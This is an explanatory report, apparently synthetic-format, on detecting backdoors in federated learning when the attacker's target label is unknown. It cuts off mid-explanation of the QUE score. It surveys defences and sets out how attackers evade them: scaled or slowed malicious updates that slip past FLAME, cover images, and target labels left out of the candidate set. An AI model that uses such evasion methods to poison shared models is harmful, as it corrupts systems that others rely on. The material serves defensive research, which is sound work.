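# Detecting backdoors in federated learning when the attacker's target label is unknown

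## Background: federated learning, backdoors and the target label

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changed model to a central server, which merges the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training and much of it is private.

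The server cannot check what a client trained on, so a malicious client can train on falsified examples, for instance to plant a backdoor in the shared model. A backdoored model works normally until an input contains a hidden signal, and then it gives an answer that the attacker picked in advance. Some defences work only if the defender knows that answer.

### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. In the standard algorithm, federated averaging, a round goes like this:

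1. The server picks a random sample of clients and sends each of them the current model, which amounts to a long list of numbers called weights.
2. Each sampled client trains that model on its own examples, often making several passes over them.
3. Each client sends its new weights to the server. Many systems send the difference from the old weights instead, known as the update, which carries the same information.
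4. The server averages what it has received, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

Clients with more data count for more in the average. If client k has n_k examples, the sampled clients have n examples between them, and client k returns the weights w_k, then

w_new = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples would get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. This relies on clients reporting their counts honestly, and an attacker has a reason to exaggerate its count, since that would give it more weight. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, therefore gives every sampled client the same weight, which here would be a third each.

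Averaging the weights of two networks does not necessarily produce a usable model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small digit-recognition networks. When the networks started from different random weights, the averaged model performed badly. When they started from the same weights and then trained on different data, the averaged model did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging resembles the second case, because every client in a round starts from the same model.

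According to *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a phone deployment might have ten million or more clients, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in a given round. The server samples clients at random, so an attacker who controls a fixed share of all phones controls a varying number of the phones in each round. The attacker's share of the clients in a round, called the malicious fraction or α, is what matters for a defence. Sun and colleagues tested a setting with one attacker among 30 participants, where α is about 3.3%.

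### What the server can see

In the plain version of the algorithm, the server receives each client's update separately and never receives the training examples. These two facts determine most of what a defender can do. Dao and colleagues assume that the server can read every update but has no clean data to check the model against. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) also assumes that the server receives updates separately, and its defence requires each client to send a short numerical summary of its data as well.

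Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol in which clients mask their updates so that the server can recover the sum but none of the individual updates. Training still works because the server needs only sums to compute an average, as *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) points out. In the early protocol, the server's computation grew with the square of the number of users, and *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system, put the practical limit at hundreds of users per group. The server therefore saw one sum per group. Secure aggregation helps an attacker because it prevents the server from spotting an odd update or tracing it to its sender, as Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues note in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018).

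So a defence that compares clients with one another needs either a system without secure aggregation or some way to make the comparison under encryption. This restriction matters in practice because Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale. However, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) says that wider use has been limited because phones must stay online through several exchanges. Google's keyboard, Gboard, has since moved to a different design, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Phones now upload encrypted training examples, and the training happens on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can decrypt the data only for programs published in advance. The operator sees only the results that those programs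 release. A filter against malicious clients could presumably run as part of such a program. Because phones no longer do any training, an attacker who controls one can falsify its examples but has no update to tamper with.

### Backdoors, triggers and target labels

This report uses an example from Wang and colleagues throughout, in which clients jointly train a model to classify photographs of road signs. A malicious client adds a small white square to each of its pictures of stop signs and changes their label from "stop" to "yield". It trains on these along with its ordinary pictures. If the attack works, the shared model still recognises a normal stop sign but classifies one with a white square as "yield".

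The white square is the trigger, the pattern or feature that activates the backdoor. "Yield" is the target label, the class that the attacker wants the model to output whenever the trigger is present. Two numbers describe how the model behaves:

- Main task accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label.

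If a model correctly classifies 970 of 1,000 clean photographs but labels 180 of 200 stop signs with white squares as "yield", its main task accuracy is 97% and its attack success rate (ASR) is 90%. The defender wants high accuracy and a low ASR, while the attacker wants both to be high because nobody would deploy a model that fails on ordinary signs.

It is not hard to train a model that misclassifies inputs containing a trigger but stays accurate on clean ones. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a US traffic-sign detector with a backdoor triggered by a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor, a gap few people would find suspicious. They also photographed a stop sign near their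 office with a real Post-it note on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In that experiment the attacker ran the entire training process. An attacker in federated learning controls only a few clients, but controls them completely, including the weights they send. Bagdasaryan and colleagues exploited this by scaling up the malicious update so that it survived the averaging. One malicious client in one round was enough to bring the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised participants achieved 50% accuracy on the backdoor, while an attacker who could only poison data needed 400. Wang and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who can train on any data but computes updates correctly and otherwise follows the protocol. Results against the weaker attacker may not hold against the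 stronger one.

The trigger can be a naturally occurring feature, such as a racing stripe on a car, rather than something pasted onto a picture. The attacker then does not have to alter the image when the model is in use. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes an intermediate attack, which uses an image-editing model to make people in photographs appear to wear black sunglasses.

Plain label flipping is a similar attack without a trigger. The malicious client relabels its stop signs as "yield" without changing the pictures, which is how *GShield* (2025) defines the attack. The model then gets worse at recognising ordinary stop signs, and a test on clean images will show this. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) had malicious clients label dogs as cats in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With 40%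 of the clients malicious, the share of dogs that the model recognised fell to zero. Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, so the operator would have to check each class separately to find the damage. Even that check misses a backdoor, because the clean test images do not contain the trigger.

The distinction between the two can be unclear. Sun and colleagues trained a digit classifier to classify certain writers' 7s as 1s while still classifying other people's 7s correctly. They added no mark to the images, so the handwriting itself acted as the trigger.

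### All-source and source-specific backdoors

A trigger may work on inputs from every class or only on some. With an all-source backdoor, which researchers usually call source-agnostic or class-agnostic, the model classifies any sign with a white square as "yield". With a source-specific backdoor, the square has this effect only on stop signs, and the model still classifies a speed-limit sign with a white square correctly.

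The road-sign attack poisoned only stop signs, but in practice a backdoor planted through one class spreads to others. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) added 200 triggered images from a single class to a traffic-sign training set, 0.5% of the total. The model assigned the target label to 99.6% of triggered images from that class and to 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. Drawing the poisoned images from more classes spread the backdoor further than adding more images from the same class. With 2,000 images from one class, the second figure rose to 67.1%, and with 2,000 images from ten classes it rose to 95.8%. The model had mostly learned to respond to the trigger regardless of which sign it appeared on.

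To confine the backdoor to one source class, the attacker has to train the model to ignore the trigger on images from other classes. Tang and colleagues did this with cover images, which come from other classes and carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. In the running example, these would be speed-limit signs with a white square, labelled "speed limit". When cover images made up 0.1% of the training data and mislabelled images 2%, the model assigned the target label to 97% of triggered images from the source class, but only 12.1% of those from other classes.

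Whether a backdoor is all-source or source-specific affects how to read its ASR. That last backdoor scores 97% when measured on stop signs but looks like a failed attack when measured on everything else. The distinction also affects which defences apply. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, found that most attacks and countermeasures concern the all-source kind, and *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) reports that most countermeasures are ineffective against the source-specific kind. Work on federated learning also focuses on the all-source kind. Dao and colleagues call it the common setup and single out one attack paper for using only one source class.

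### Representations

A neural network processes an image in layers, and the final layer turns a vector of numbers into a score for each class. That vector is the image's representation. Images that the network treats as similar tend to have representations that lie close together.

Backdoors can be visible in a model's representations. In an infected traffic-sign model, Tang and colleagues found that triggered images from two different classes had overlapping representations, while clean images of the target class lay elsewhere, even though the model gave all of them the same label. In the road-sign model, real yield signs would similarly form one cluster and stop signs with white squares another. Source-specific backdoors are harder to see this way because cover images make the network use the sign as well as the square, which brings the two clusters closer together.

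A federated server has no images to run through the network. In the defence of Wang and colleagues, each client does it locally: it computes the representations of all its examples with a given label, averages them, and sends the server that one average vector. Suppose a fraction p of a client's "yield" examples are really stop signs with white squares. The client's average is then

(1 − p) · (average of its real yield signs) + p · (average of its triggered stop signs)

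If p is a quarter, the vector has moved a quarter of the way from the real yield signs towards the triggered ones. The server looks for clients whose vectors have moved this way. Averaging partly protects privacy but dilutes the signal, and an attacker who poisons less data moves the vector less.

### Client heterogeneity

Honest clients also differ in the data they hold. McMahan and colleagues treated this as a defining property of federated learning, since no one user's data represents the whole population. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives typical cases: hospitals that specialise in different diseases hold different mixtures of diagnoses, phones in cities and in the countryside photograph different scenes, and some devices collect more data than others. Client heterogeneity in the strict sense is the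 degree to which honest clients hold different mixtures of classes, as in the hospital example.

To a defender, an honest client with unusual data can look like a malicious one. A client that photographed all its yield signs in snow may send an average vector far from everyone else's. Another may have only two yield signs, which makes its average mostly noise, or none, which leaves no average to compare. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that outlier-based methods may struggle to separate this natural variation from an attack.

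Experimenters often create heterogeneity by dividing a standard dataset among simulated clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Smaller values of the distribution's parameter make the division more uneven. (Papers often write this parameter as α too, but it is unrelated to the malicious fraction.) Dao and colleagues use 0.5 and report that earlier work used values from 0.2 to 0.9, so detection rates from different papers may not be comparable.

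### Why the unknown label is a problem

Every stop sign that the attacker mislabels ends up in the "yield" class. A defender who knows this can ask each client for its average "yield" representation, look for outliers and ignore all other classes. The basic version of the defence by Wang and colleagues works this way. It assumes the target label is known, but defenders usually don't know it. Sun and colleagues write that the attacker's goal is "often unknown a priori", which they give as one reason why backdoors are harder to detect than attacks that make the whole model worse.

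A defender who does not know the target label has to search class by class, because pooling the classes weakens the signal and adds noise. Suppose yield signs make up a tenth of a malicious client's data and a quarter of them are poisoned. The client's average over the "yield" class moves 25% of the way towards the triggered images, but its average over all its data moves only 2.5% of the way. The all-data averages of honest clients also vary a good deal just because they hold different mixtures of signs.

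A defender with no prior knowledge of the target label must run one search for each of the L classes. The candidate set is the set of labels that the defender thinks could be the target, and outside information may shrink it. Wang and colleagues extend their defence, shadow learning, to an unknown target by training a separate model for each label in the candidate set. The amount of work depends heavily on the task. The traffic-sign detector of Gu and colleagues had three broad classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, but a next-word predictor of the kind that Bagdasaryan and colleagues discuss may choose among 50,000 words, each a possible target.

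All of this assumes that there is one target label to find. The attacker chooses the label and may change it, because the threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues allows malicious clients to change their training from one round to the next. *Beyond Corner Patches* describes its target label as fixed for all triggered samples "in our experiments", but this is an experimental choice that a real attacker need not make.

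## Deciding whether to search for the target label

Searching every class takes a lot of computation, so the server's operator should first consider whether the defence needs the target label. Many defences work without it. The server compares whole updates with one another, drops or weakens the unusual ones, and averages what remains. This can be enough when honest clients hold similar data, or when the server has some clean data of its own. The case for examining clients label by label is much stronger when honest clients' data differ and the server has no clean data.

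### Comparing whole updates

Two older defences, Multi-Krum and FLAME, still serve as standard comparisons. In Multi-Krum (2017), the server adds up each update's distances to its nearest neighbours. It accepts the update with the smallest total, repeats this on the rest until it has a set number of updates, and averages those. Multi-Krum was designed against attackers who want to stop the model from learning at all, and its guarantee assumes that clients hold similar data, as Li and Dai point out in *BackdoorIndicator* (2024).

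In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) combined filtering, clipping and noise. The server groups the clients' models by the direction of their weight vectors and rejects those that point in unusual directions. It then clips the remaining updates, shortening any that are longer than the median, and adds random noise to weaken whatever is left of a backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues concede that the filter cannot catch every backdoored model, since the attacker controls both the direction and the length of its update. They designed the filter to remove the updates with the most effect and relied on clipping and noise to handle the rest.

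Li and Dai tested how easily an attacker can get past that filter. They trained a CIFAR-10 model on 100 clients with very uneven data. Each round used ten clients, one of them malicious. Honest clients used a learning rate of 0.05. The attacker used a lower rate, which brought its update closer to theirs.

| Attacker's learning rate | Malicious updates detected | Honest updates rejected | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
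| 0.055 | 100% | 33.6% | 13.0% |
| 0.04 | 38.8% | 40.1% | 90.8% |
| 0.025 | 1.6% | 44.0% | 88.1% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 44.2% | 83.0% |

At the lowest rate, FLAME rejected almost half of the honest updates and none of the malicious ones, which is worse than rejecting clients at random. Training more slowly weakened the attack only slightly. Li and Dai also tested four attack algorithms with different triggers and starting points. In the 36 combinations that used three of these algorithms, FLAME detected at most 2.4% of the malicious updates and Multi-Krum at most 0.8%. Against the fourth, Chameleon, which aims to make backdoors last longer, FLAME detected 4.0% in one test. Li and Dai were promoting a rival defence, which plants a test task in the model, but they exploited a weakness that Nguyen and colleagues had already conceded.

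### AlignIns: a closer look at direction

AlignIns is a more recent filter of the same general type, from Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*. The server makes two measurements on each update:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between the update and the current shared model, which shows whether the two point in similar directions.
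2. It takes a majority vote among the clients on whether each weight should go up or down. Then it picks the 30% of weights that the client changed most and computes the share of them that moved with the majority. If a client's 300 most-changed weights include 60 that moved against the majority, it scores 0.8.

For each measurement, the server subtracts the median over all clients and divides by the standard deviation. By default, it rejects any client more than one standard deviation from the median on either measurement. It clips the remaining updates to their median length and averages them. Restricting the vote to the most-changed weights matters because a large network has many unimportant weights whose signs are mostly noise.

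The results with similar clients are very good. Xu and colleagues used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and averaged over three attacks. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the ASR from 61.68% to 2.21%, while removing exactly the malicious clients would have left 2.06%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reduced the ASR from 97.52% to 0.59%. Main task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both datasets.

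Uneven class mixtures made the problem harder. In a CIFAR-10 test with such clients, the attack success rate was 77.58% with the first measurement alone and 94.07% with the second alone. Using both lowered the rate to 47.04%, and adding the clipping step lowered it to 1.70%. The low final rate therefore depends heavily on clipping, not just on identifying the attackers. The theoretical guarantee requires that fewer than a third of the clients are malicious.

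*DoBlock*, by Tan, Li and colleagues, tested AlignIns with clients that all classified digits but whose images came from four collections that look quite different, including handwriting and house numbers. The average ASR was 62.28% with AlignIns, 95.87% with FLAME and 98.59% with Multi-Krum, compared with 99.39% with no defence. AlignIns also reduced main task accuracy from 81.99% to 58.02%. AlignIns therefore seems to work when clients hold different mixtures of classes, but not when their images of the same class look different. Examining one label at a time would not obviously solve this second problem, because the representations of a handwritten 3 and a photographed 3 may be far apart.

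### What clean data can replace

A server with some clean data can also filter out malicious updates and fine-tune the averaged model, which means training it a little further on clean examples. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relates these two defenses to δ, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. When δ is large, the malicious updates are outliers and a filter can remove them. When δ is small, they pass the filter but plant only a weak backdoor, which fine-tuning can erase. Fine-tuning does not work against a strong backdoor, because removing it would also damage the model's ordinary performance.

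Suppose a filter stops every backdoor with δ above δ₁, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with δ below δ₂. An attacker who faces both defences can succeed only with a δ between these values, and there is no such gap if δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences meet this condition. Their evidence comes from experiments in which they attacked existing filters paired with a version of fine-tuning that limits the size of each training step.

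They used 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious, and let the attacker see all honest updates before sending its own. For fine-tuning, the server had 2,000 clean images, 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set. With eight malicious clients the ASR was as follows:

| Filter | Filter alone | With fine-tuning | Accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 98.25% | 13.66% | 74.86% |
| Krum | 99.98% | 26.87% | 76.03% |
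| Multi-Metrics | 99.30% | 35.51% | 79.56% |

Krum is the version of Multi-Krum that keeps a single update, and Multi-Metrics combines three measures of distance. Accuracy was 84.64% without any defence, so the protection lowers accuracy by between five and ten percentage points. Fine-tuning alone failed against one malicious client, with an attack success rate of 87.47%. Fine-tuning combined with a median-based averaging rule failed against two malicious clients, so the choice of averaging rule matters.

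Fenaux and colleagues call the three combinations in the table "undefeated", but their threshold is an ASR of 50%. A model could meet that threshold and still assign a third of all triggered inputs to the attacker's label, which would make it a poor choice for reading road signs. The combinations did much better against attacks that do not adapt to the defence, with an ASR between 3% and 4% in all but one case. Results with uneven class mixtures were close to those in the table.

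Clean data can also improve the detection of malicious clients. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, have the server run a few clean samples of every class through each client's model. For each client, the server records how similar the outputs are for every pair of samples. It compares these tables of similarities between clients, removes the outliers and repeats until none remain. This covers all classes at once, so no search is necessary. Over 30 attack configurations, the average F1 score was 97.6%. (F1 combines the share of malicious clients that the method finds with the share of its accusations that are correct.)

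These methods are a reasonable first choice if the server has a small, representative clean dataset. Many federated systems exist because nobody can collect such a dataset, and in those systems the server has only what the clients send.

### How much each client has to report

Wang and colleagues measured what a defender gains by looking at one label. Their defence, shadow learning, filters out suspicious clients and trains a separate model on the rest. They varied how much detail the clients send to the filter:

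- In a user-level report, a client sends the average representation of all its examples.
- In a label-level report, it averages only the examples with the target label.
- In a sample-level report, it sends the representation of every example with the target label, and the server filters out individual examples.

The user-level filter does not need the target label, but the rest of the procedure still used it in these tests. The data were handwritten digits from EMNIST. Wang and colleagues created similar clients by shuffling the images and giving each client 100 of them, and naturally varied clients by giving each one the digits of a single writer. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

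| Clients | α | User-level | Label-level | Sample-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.15 | 2.16% | 0.67% | not reported |
| Similar | 0.45 | 13.38% | 5.02% | not reported |
| Naturally varied | 0.15 | 57.19% | 3.07% | 1.07% |
| Naturally varied | 0.45 | 73.59% | 11.06% | 5.34% |

With similar clients and a moderate α, the filter works nearly as well without the target label as with it. With naturally varied clients, it works only with the label. Replacing one overall average with one average per label improves the result far more than the further step of adding sample-level reports.

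Wang and colleagues then increased the heterogeneity, with α at 0.15 and user-level reports. At levels of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the ASR was 2.16%, 3.34%, 9.69%, 25.08%, 48.16% and 67.56%, respectively. Their definition reverses this scale, but the ASRs at 0 and 1 match their separate results for similar and very uneven clients. The ASR stays below 10% up to 0.4 and then rises quickly, so a server whose clients differ only mildly may not need to search.

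Pooling the classes dilutes the attack, as in the road-sign example. In the EMNIST test with similar clients, an honest client held ten images of each digit, while a malicious client's ten images labelled "1" were all triggered 7s. Triggered images therefore made up all of the malicious client's average for label "1" but only a tenth of its overall average. The resulting shift in the overall average is still visible when the honest clients' averages are nearly identical.

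In the most uneven split, each client held 25 images of each of just four digits. If two honest clients share three digits and differ in the fourth, their overall averages differ by a quarter of the distance between the typical representations of the two digits they don't share. If the distances are comparable, this harmless difference is more than twice the shift that the attack causes. Comparing each digit separately, 1s only with other 1s, removes this difference.

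Knowing the label is not enough, however. After 1,200 rounds with similar clients and an α of 0.15, Wang and colleagues measured an ASR of 100% for both FLAME and Multi-Krum. A filter that used label-level reports but not shadow learning's separate model still ended with an ASR of 98.99%. A few malicious updates get past the filter in each round, and their effect accumulates. Xu and colleagues trained for only 100 to 150 rounds, so their results do not show whether AlignIns would remain effective over more rounds.

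### The privacy cost of finer reports

More detailed reports reveal more about each client. A user-level report combines all of a client's data into one vector. If the target label is unknown, label-level reports require a vector for every label in the candidate set, and the server can infer from a missing vector that the client has no examples of that class. For a hospital, this could reveal which diseases it treats. A sample-level report describes individual images and reveals how many there are. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sample-level reports weaken privacy.

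Wang and colleagues' method cannot use ordinary secure aggregation, so as a partial remedy they tried adding random noise to all updates and representations before the clients send them. With similar clients and an α of 0.15, noise with a variance of 0.01 lowered main task accuracy from 99.7% to 99.4% and did not weaken the defence. A variance of 1 cut accuracy to 87.3%. Differentially private training uses similar noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single example, but Wang and colleagues do not state how much privacy their noise levels would guarantee.

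### Narrowing the candidate set

A server that decides to search can save work by leaving out labels that an attacker has little reason to choose. The harm depends on both the true label and the wrong one, so it helps to consider them in pairs. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a model that reads a 30 km/h speed limit as 80 km/h. Reading a 70 as an 80 would matter much less. Any label that is the wrong one in a harmful pair belongs in the candidate set. For a car, that includes "yield" and the higher speed limits, but a sign for a scenic viewpoint could probably be left out.

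Choosing candidate target labels depends on guessing the attacker's motive. An attacker who wants to cause traffic jams, for instance, would want cars to detect stop signs where there are none. An attacker who can guess which labels the defender will consider can pick a different one.

A client's update contains some evidence of which labels it trained on. The output layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, and training on an image labelled "yield" adjusts the yield neuron to raise its score. A client with many such images therefore tends to change that neuron more. *DeepSight* (2022) presents a defence in which the server adds up the changes to each output neuron to estimate roughly how often each label occurs in a client's data. As Li and Dai explain, the method assumes that malicious clients train on less varied data than honest ones. The server groups similar updates, rejects groups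 that look poisoned and clips the rest.

DeepSight filters updates without identifying the target label. A server could still use its measurements to look for that label, adding a label to the candidate set when a few clients change the corresponding neuron unusually strongly. Such a change would be weak evidence of an attack, since an honest client near a busy junction may have many yield signs. An attack may also produce no unusual change, because a malicious client can replace its real yield signs with the same number of triggered stop signs, which leaves the label count unchanged. The attackers in the EMNIST test with similar clients did this, and had ten images labelled "1" like every other client. In the 36 combinations where Li and Dai found FLAME and Multi-Krum so weak, DeepSight never detected more than 10.4% of the malicious updates. Strong output-layer changes are therefore a reason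 to add a label or examine it early, but their absence is not a reason to exclude one.

If the server leaves the attacker's target label out of the candidate set, shadow learning gives no protection against the backdoor. In the version for unknown targets, the server trains filtered models only for labels in the candidate set. For every other label, it relies on the backbone model, which trains on all clients without filtering and is presumably backdoored. Suppose the attacker's target is "yield" and the server has listed only speed limits. The backbone model classifies a stop sign with a white square as "yield", and the server accepts that prediction because "yield" is not on its list.

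If the operator left the attacker's target label out of the candidate set, nothing would alert them to the mistake. Main task accuracy stays high, and the search still produces suspects because it ranks the candidates against each other and always keeps the top few. With CIFAR-10, it is safer to include all ten classes, since an unnecessary label adds only one extra model for the server, while a missing target label can leave it with no defence. Narrowing the set is worth the risk only when there are too many labels to examine, as in next-word prediction.

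## Training a candidate model for each label

In shadow learning, Wang and colleagues handle an unknown target label by repeating the same procedure for each candidate label. Most of the method's detail is therefore in the version for a single known label.

The published version, *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2023), presents a defence designed for continuous training. Many federated systems keep training because their data keep changing, and a defence that works for a few hundred rounds may fail over thousands.

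### Backdoor leakage

Even a good filter misses some malicious updates, and these accumulate over many rounds. Suppose 50 clients take part in each round, 3% of them are malicious on average, and the filter catches 95% of the malicious updates. Over 12,000 rounds, the attacker sends about 18,000 updates, and about 900 of them get into the model. They all push the model towards the same label for the same trigger. Honest clients have no triggered images, so their data doesn't counteract this. Wang and colleagues call this gradual build-up "backdoor leakage".

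The experiments used an α of 3% and ran for 12,000 rounds on data that did not change. With every existing defence tested, including Multi-Krum and FLAME, the attack success rate (ASR) approached 100% on EMNIST and CIFAR-10, about 85% on CIFAR-100, and about 70% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With shadow learning, the ASR was 0.13% on EMNIST, 0.92% on CIFAR-10, 2.7% on CIFAR-100 and 3.0% on Tiny ImageNet.

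The attacker in these tests only had to poison some data and wait. Fenaux and colleagues have since broken most single defences with one or two malicious clients out of 20, using a better-informed attacker who sees every honest update.

### Stopping before the model learns the backdoor

If leakage takes time, the server could stop training early. This works when there are few attackers. On EMNIST with an α of 3%, the model reached 99% main task accuracy while its ASR was still at most 1%. With an α of 25%, the model learned the backdoor faster than it learned the digits. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern on several datasets, and the α at which early stopping fails depends on how hard the main task is.

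A filter can bring a high α down to a level where early stopping works. It only has to catch enough attackers during the short time that the model trains, rather than every attacker in every round for thousands of rounds. But a model that has stopped training can't adapt to changes in the data, so shadow learning uses a second model that never stops training.

### How the two models divide the work

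The backbone model, which trains on all clients in every round, is presumably backdoored but stays up to date. The candidate model has the same architecture, but the server starts it from random weights, trains it only on clients that pass the filter, and stops training early.

When the system is in use, every input goes to the backbone model first. If the backbone predicts any label other than the target, that prediction stands. If it predicts the target label, the input goes to the candidate model, whose prediction is final. With "yield" as the target label, this gives the following results:

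- The backbone classifies an ordinary stop sign as "stop", and the candidate model never sees it.
- The backbone classifies a stop sign with a white square as "yield". The candidate model, which has not learned the backdoor, classifies it as "stop".
- The backbone classifies a real yield sign as "yield", and the candidate model agrees.

The system can therefore output "yield" only if both models do, so its attack success rate can't be higher than the candidate model's. The rule also limits how much a mediocre candidate model can reduce accuracy, which matters because the candidate model has trained for less time and on fewer clients. If yield signs make up a tenth of all signs and the candidate model fails to recognise 5% of them, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

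The backbone contributes little to security when the data stay the same. On unchanging EMNIST data with an α of 0.45, Wang and colleagues found that a single model with the same filter and early stopping came fairly close to the full method. The gap was much larger when the data changed.

The backbone also supplies the representations that the filter examines. Its backdoor may help the filter, because a network that responds to the white square is more likely to represent a stop sign with a square differently from a real yield sign.

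### When training starts and stops

The server can't look at the clients' data, so it decides when to train the candidate model from accuracy figures that the clients report. For a known target label, a training cycle goes like this:

1. In each round, the server trains the backbone on all sampled clients. Each client reports the backbone's accuracy on its own training examples with the target label, and the server averages these figures.
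2. When the average changes by less than 0.05% from one round to the next, the server treats the backbone as converged on that label. It collects the clients' average representations, computes a filter from them, and starts training the candidate model.
3. In each later round, it applies the filter to that round's clients and trains the candidate model on those that pass. These clients report the candidate model's accuracy on the target label.
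4. When that accuracy also changes by less than 0.05%, the server stops training the candidate model.
5. If the backbone's accuracy on the target label later moves by more than 2% between rounds, the server concludes that the data have changed. It discards the filter, starts a new candidate model from random weights, and returns to step 2.

In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 example, with an α of 0.15, the backbone converged and the candidate model started training at round 600.

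In the EMNIST test with similar clients, 50 clients with ten images of each digit hold 500 images of the target digit in total, so one image changes accuracy by 0.2%. The 0.05% rule therefore counts the backbone as converged only when it classifies exactly the same number of these images correctly in two consecutive rounds. The 2% rule for starting over corresponds to a change of more than ten images.

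In step 4, the server ignores the lowest fraction α of reported accuracies, using the α it assumes. A malicious client that gets past the filter has stop signs labelled "yield", so a candidate model without the backdoor is marked wrong on them. If the server counted that client's accuracy, it would keep training until the model learned the false labels, which early stopping is meant to prevent. All of these signals depend on clients reporting honestly. Wang and colleagues assume that malicious clients falsify only their data, but an attacker who could also falsify the reported accuracies might delay the stop or trigger needless retraining.

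### The SPECTRE filter

Shadow learning works with any filter that separates suspicious clients from the rest. Wang and colleagues chose SPECTRE because it had the slowest leakage of the defences they compared. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) developed SPECTRE for centralised training, where the defender has all the images and wants to remove the poisoned ones.

It improves on a simpler filter from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018). That filter takes the representations of all images with a given label and finds the direction along which they vary most. It scores each image by its distance from the average along this direction, and the defender removes the highest-scoring images and retrains the model. This works if the attack causes most of the variation. Often it doesn't, because real images of one class also differ in many ways.

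Hayase and colleagues showed that the older filter can make a backdoor more effective. They added 125 photographs of trucks, each with one altered pixel and the label "deer", to the 5,000 deer in CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the ASR was 62.7%. The older filter removed real deer and none of the trucks, so the ASR rose to 83.4% after retraining. SPECTRE removed 122 of the trucks, and the ASR fell to zero.

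In the federated version, the filter works on clients rather than images. Its input for each client j is a single vector h_j, the client's average representation for the label in question.

#### Projection

A representation can have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a few dozen vectors are far too few to estimate reliably how the representations vary across all of them. The server therefore keeps only the k directions along which the clients' vectors vary most. If the columns of U are these directions, each client's vector h_j becomes the k-dimensional vector Uᵀh_j.

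The projection may discard the direction that reveals the attack if k is too small, and the estimates in the next step become unreliable if k is too large. Across a range of attacks on CIFAR-10, Hayase and colleagues removed an average of 76.5% of the poisoned images with k at 20 and 86.8% with k at 100, but each setting failed almost completely against at least one attack. A procedure that tries many values of k and picks the one with the highest average outlier score removed 98.2% on average and 87.1% in the worst case. In shadow learning, the operator has to choose a fixed k.

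#### Robust estimates and whitening

Next, the server estimates the mean μ of the honest clients' vectors and their covariance matrix C, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so it uses a robust estimator, which is designed to give nearly correct estimates even when some of the data are false. The estimator compares the spread of the vectors with what a Gaussian distribution would produce. If some measure of spread is too large, it removes the vectors most responsible and repeats the comparison.

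The server then whitens the vectors, which means rescaling them so that honest clients vary equally in every direction:

z_j = C^(−1/2) · (Uᵀh_j − μ)

Suppose honest clients' "yield" vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction, perhaps because some photographs are much darker than others, and 1 along a second. The attack moves a malicious client's vector by 5 along the second direction. Before whitening, ordinary differences in brightness hide this shift. After whitening, honest clients have a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, and the malicious client lies 5 standard deviations away.

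Whitening with an ordinary covariance estimate would defeat the purpose. The ordinary estimate includes the malicious vectors, so it counts the shift as normal variation and scales it down with everything else. After such whitening, the data have the same variance in every direction and the attack no longer stands out in any of them. Hayase and colleagues tested this on the attack with 125 altered trucks. Without whitening, the filter removed none of them. With ordinary whitening it removed 51, and with robust whitening 124. (The last figure differs slightly from the 122 in their main test.)

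#### The QUE score

The server now needs a single score for how unusual each client is. It could use the length of z_j, which weights all directions equally. This works well when the malicious vectors stand out in many directions, but if they stand out in only one, random variation in the others obscures the difference. The server could instead use only the direction in which the whitened vectors vary most, but this misses most of the difference when it is spread across many directions.

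The QUE score is a compromise between the two. With n clients, the server first computes the covariance of all whitened vectors, including the malicious ones:

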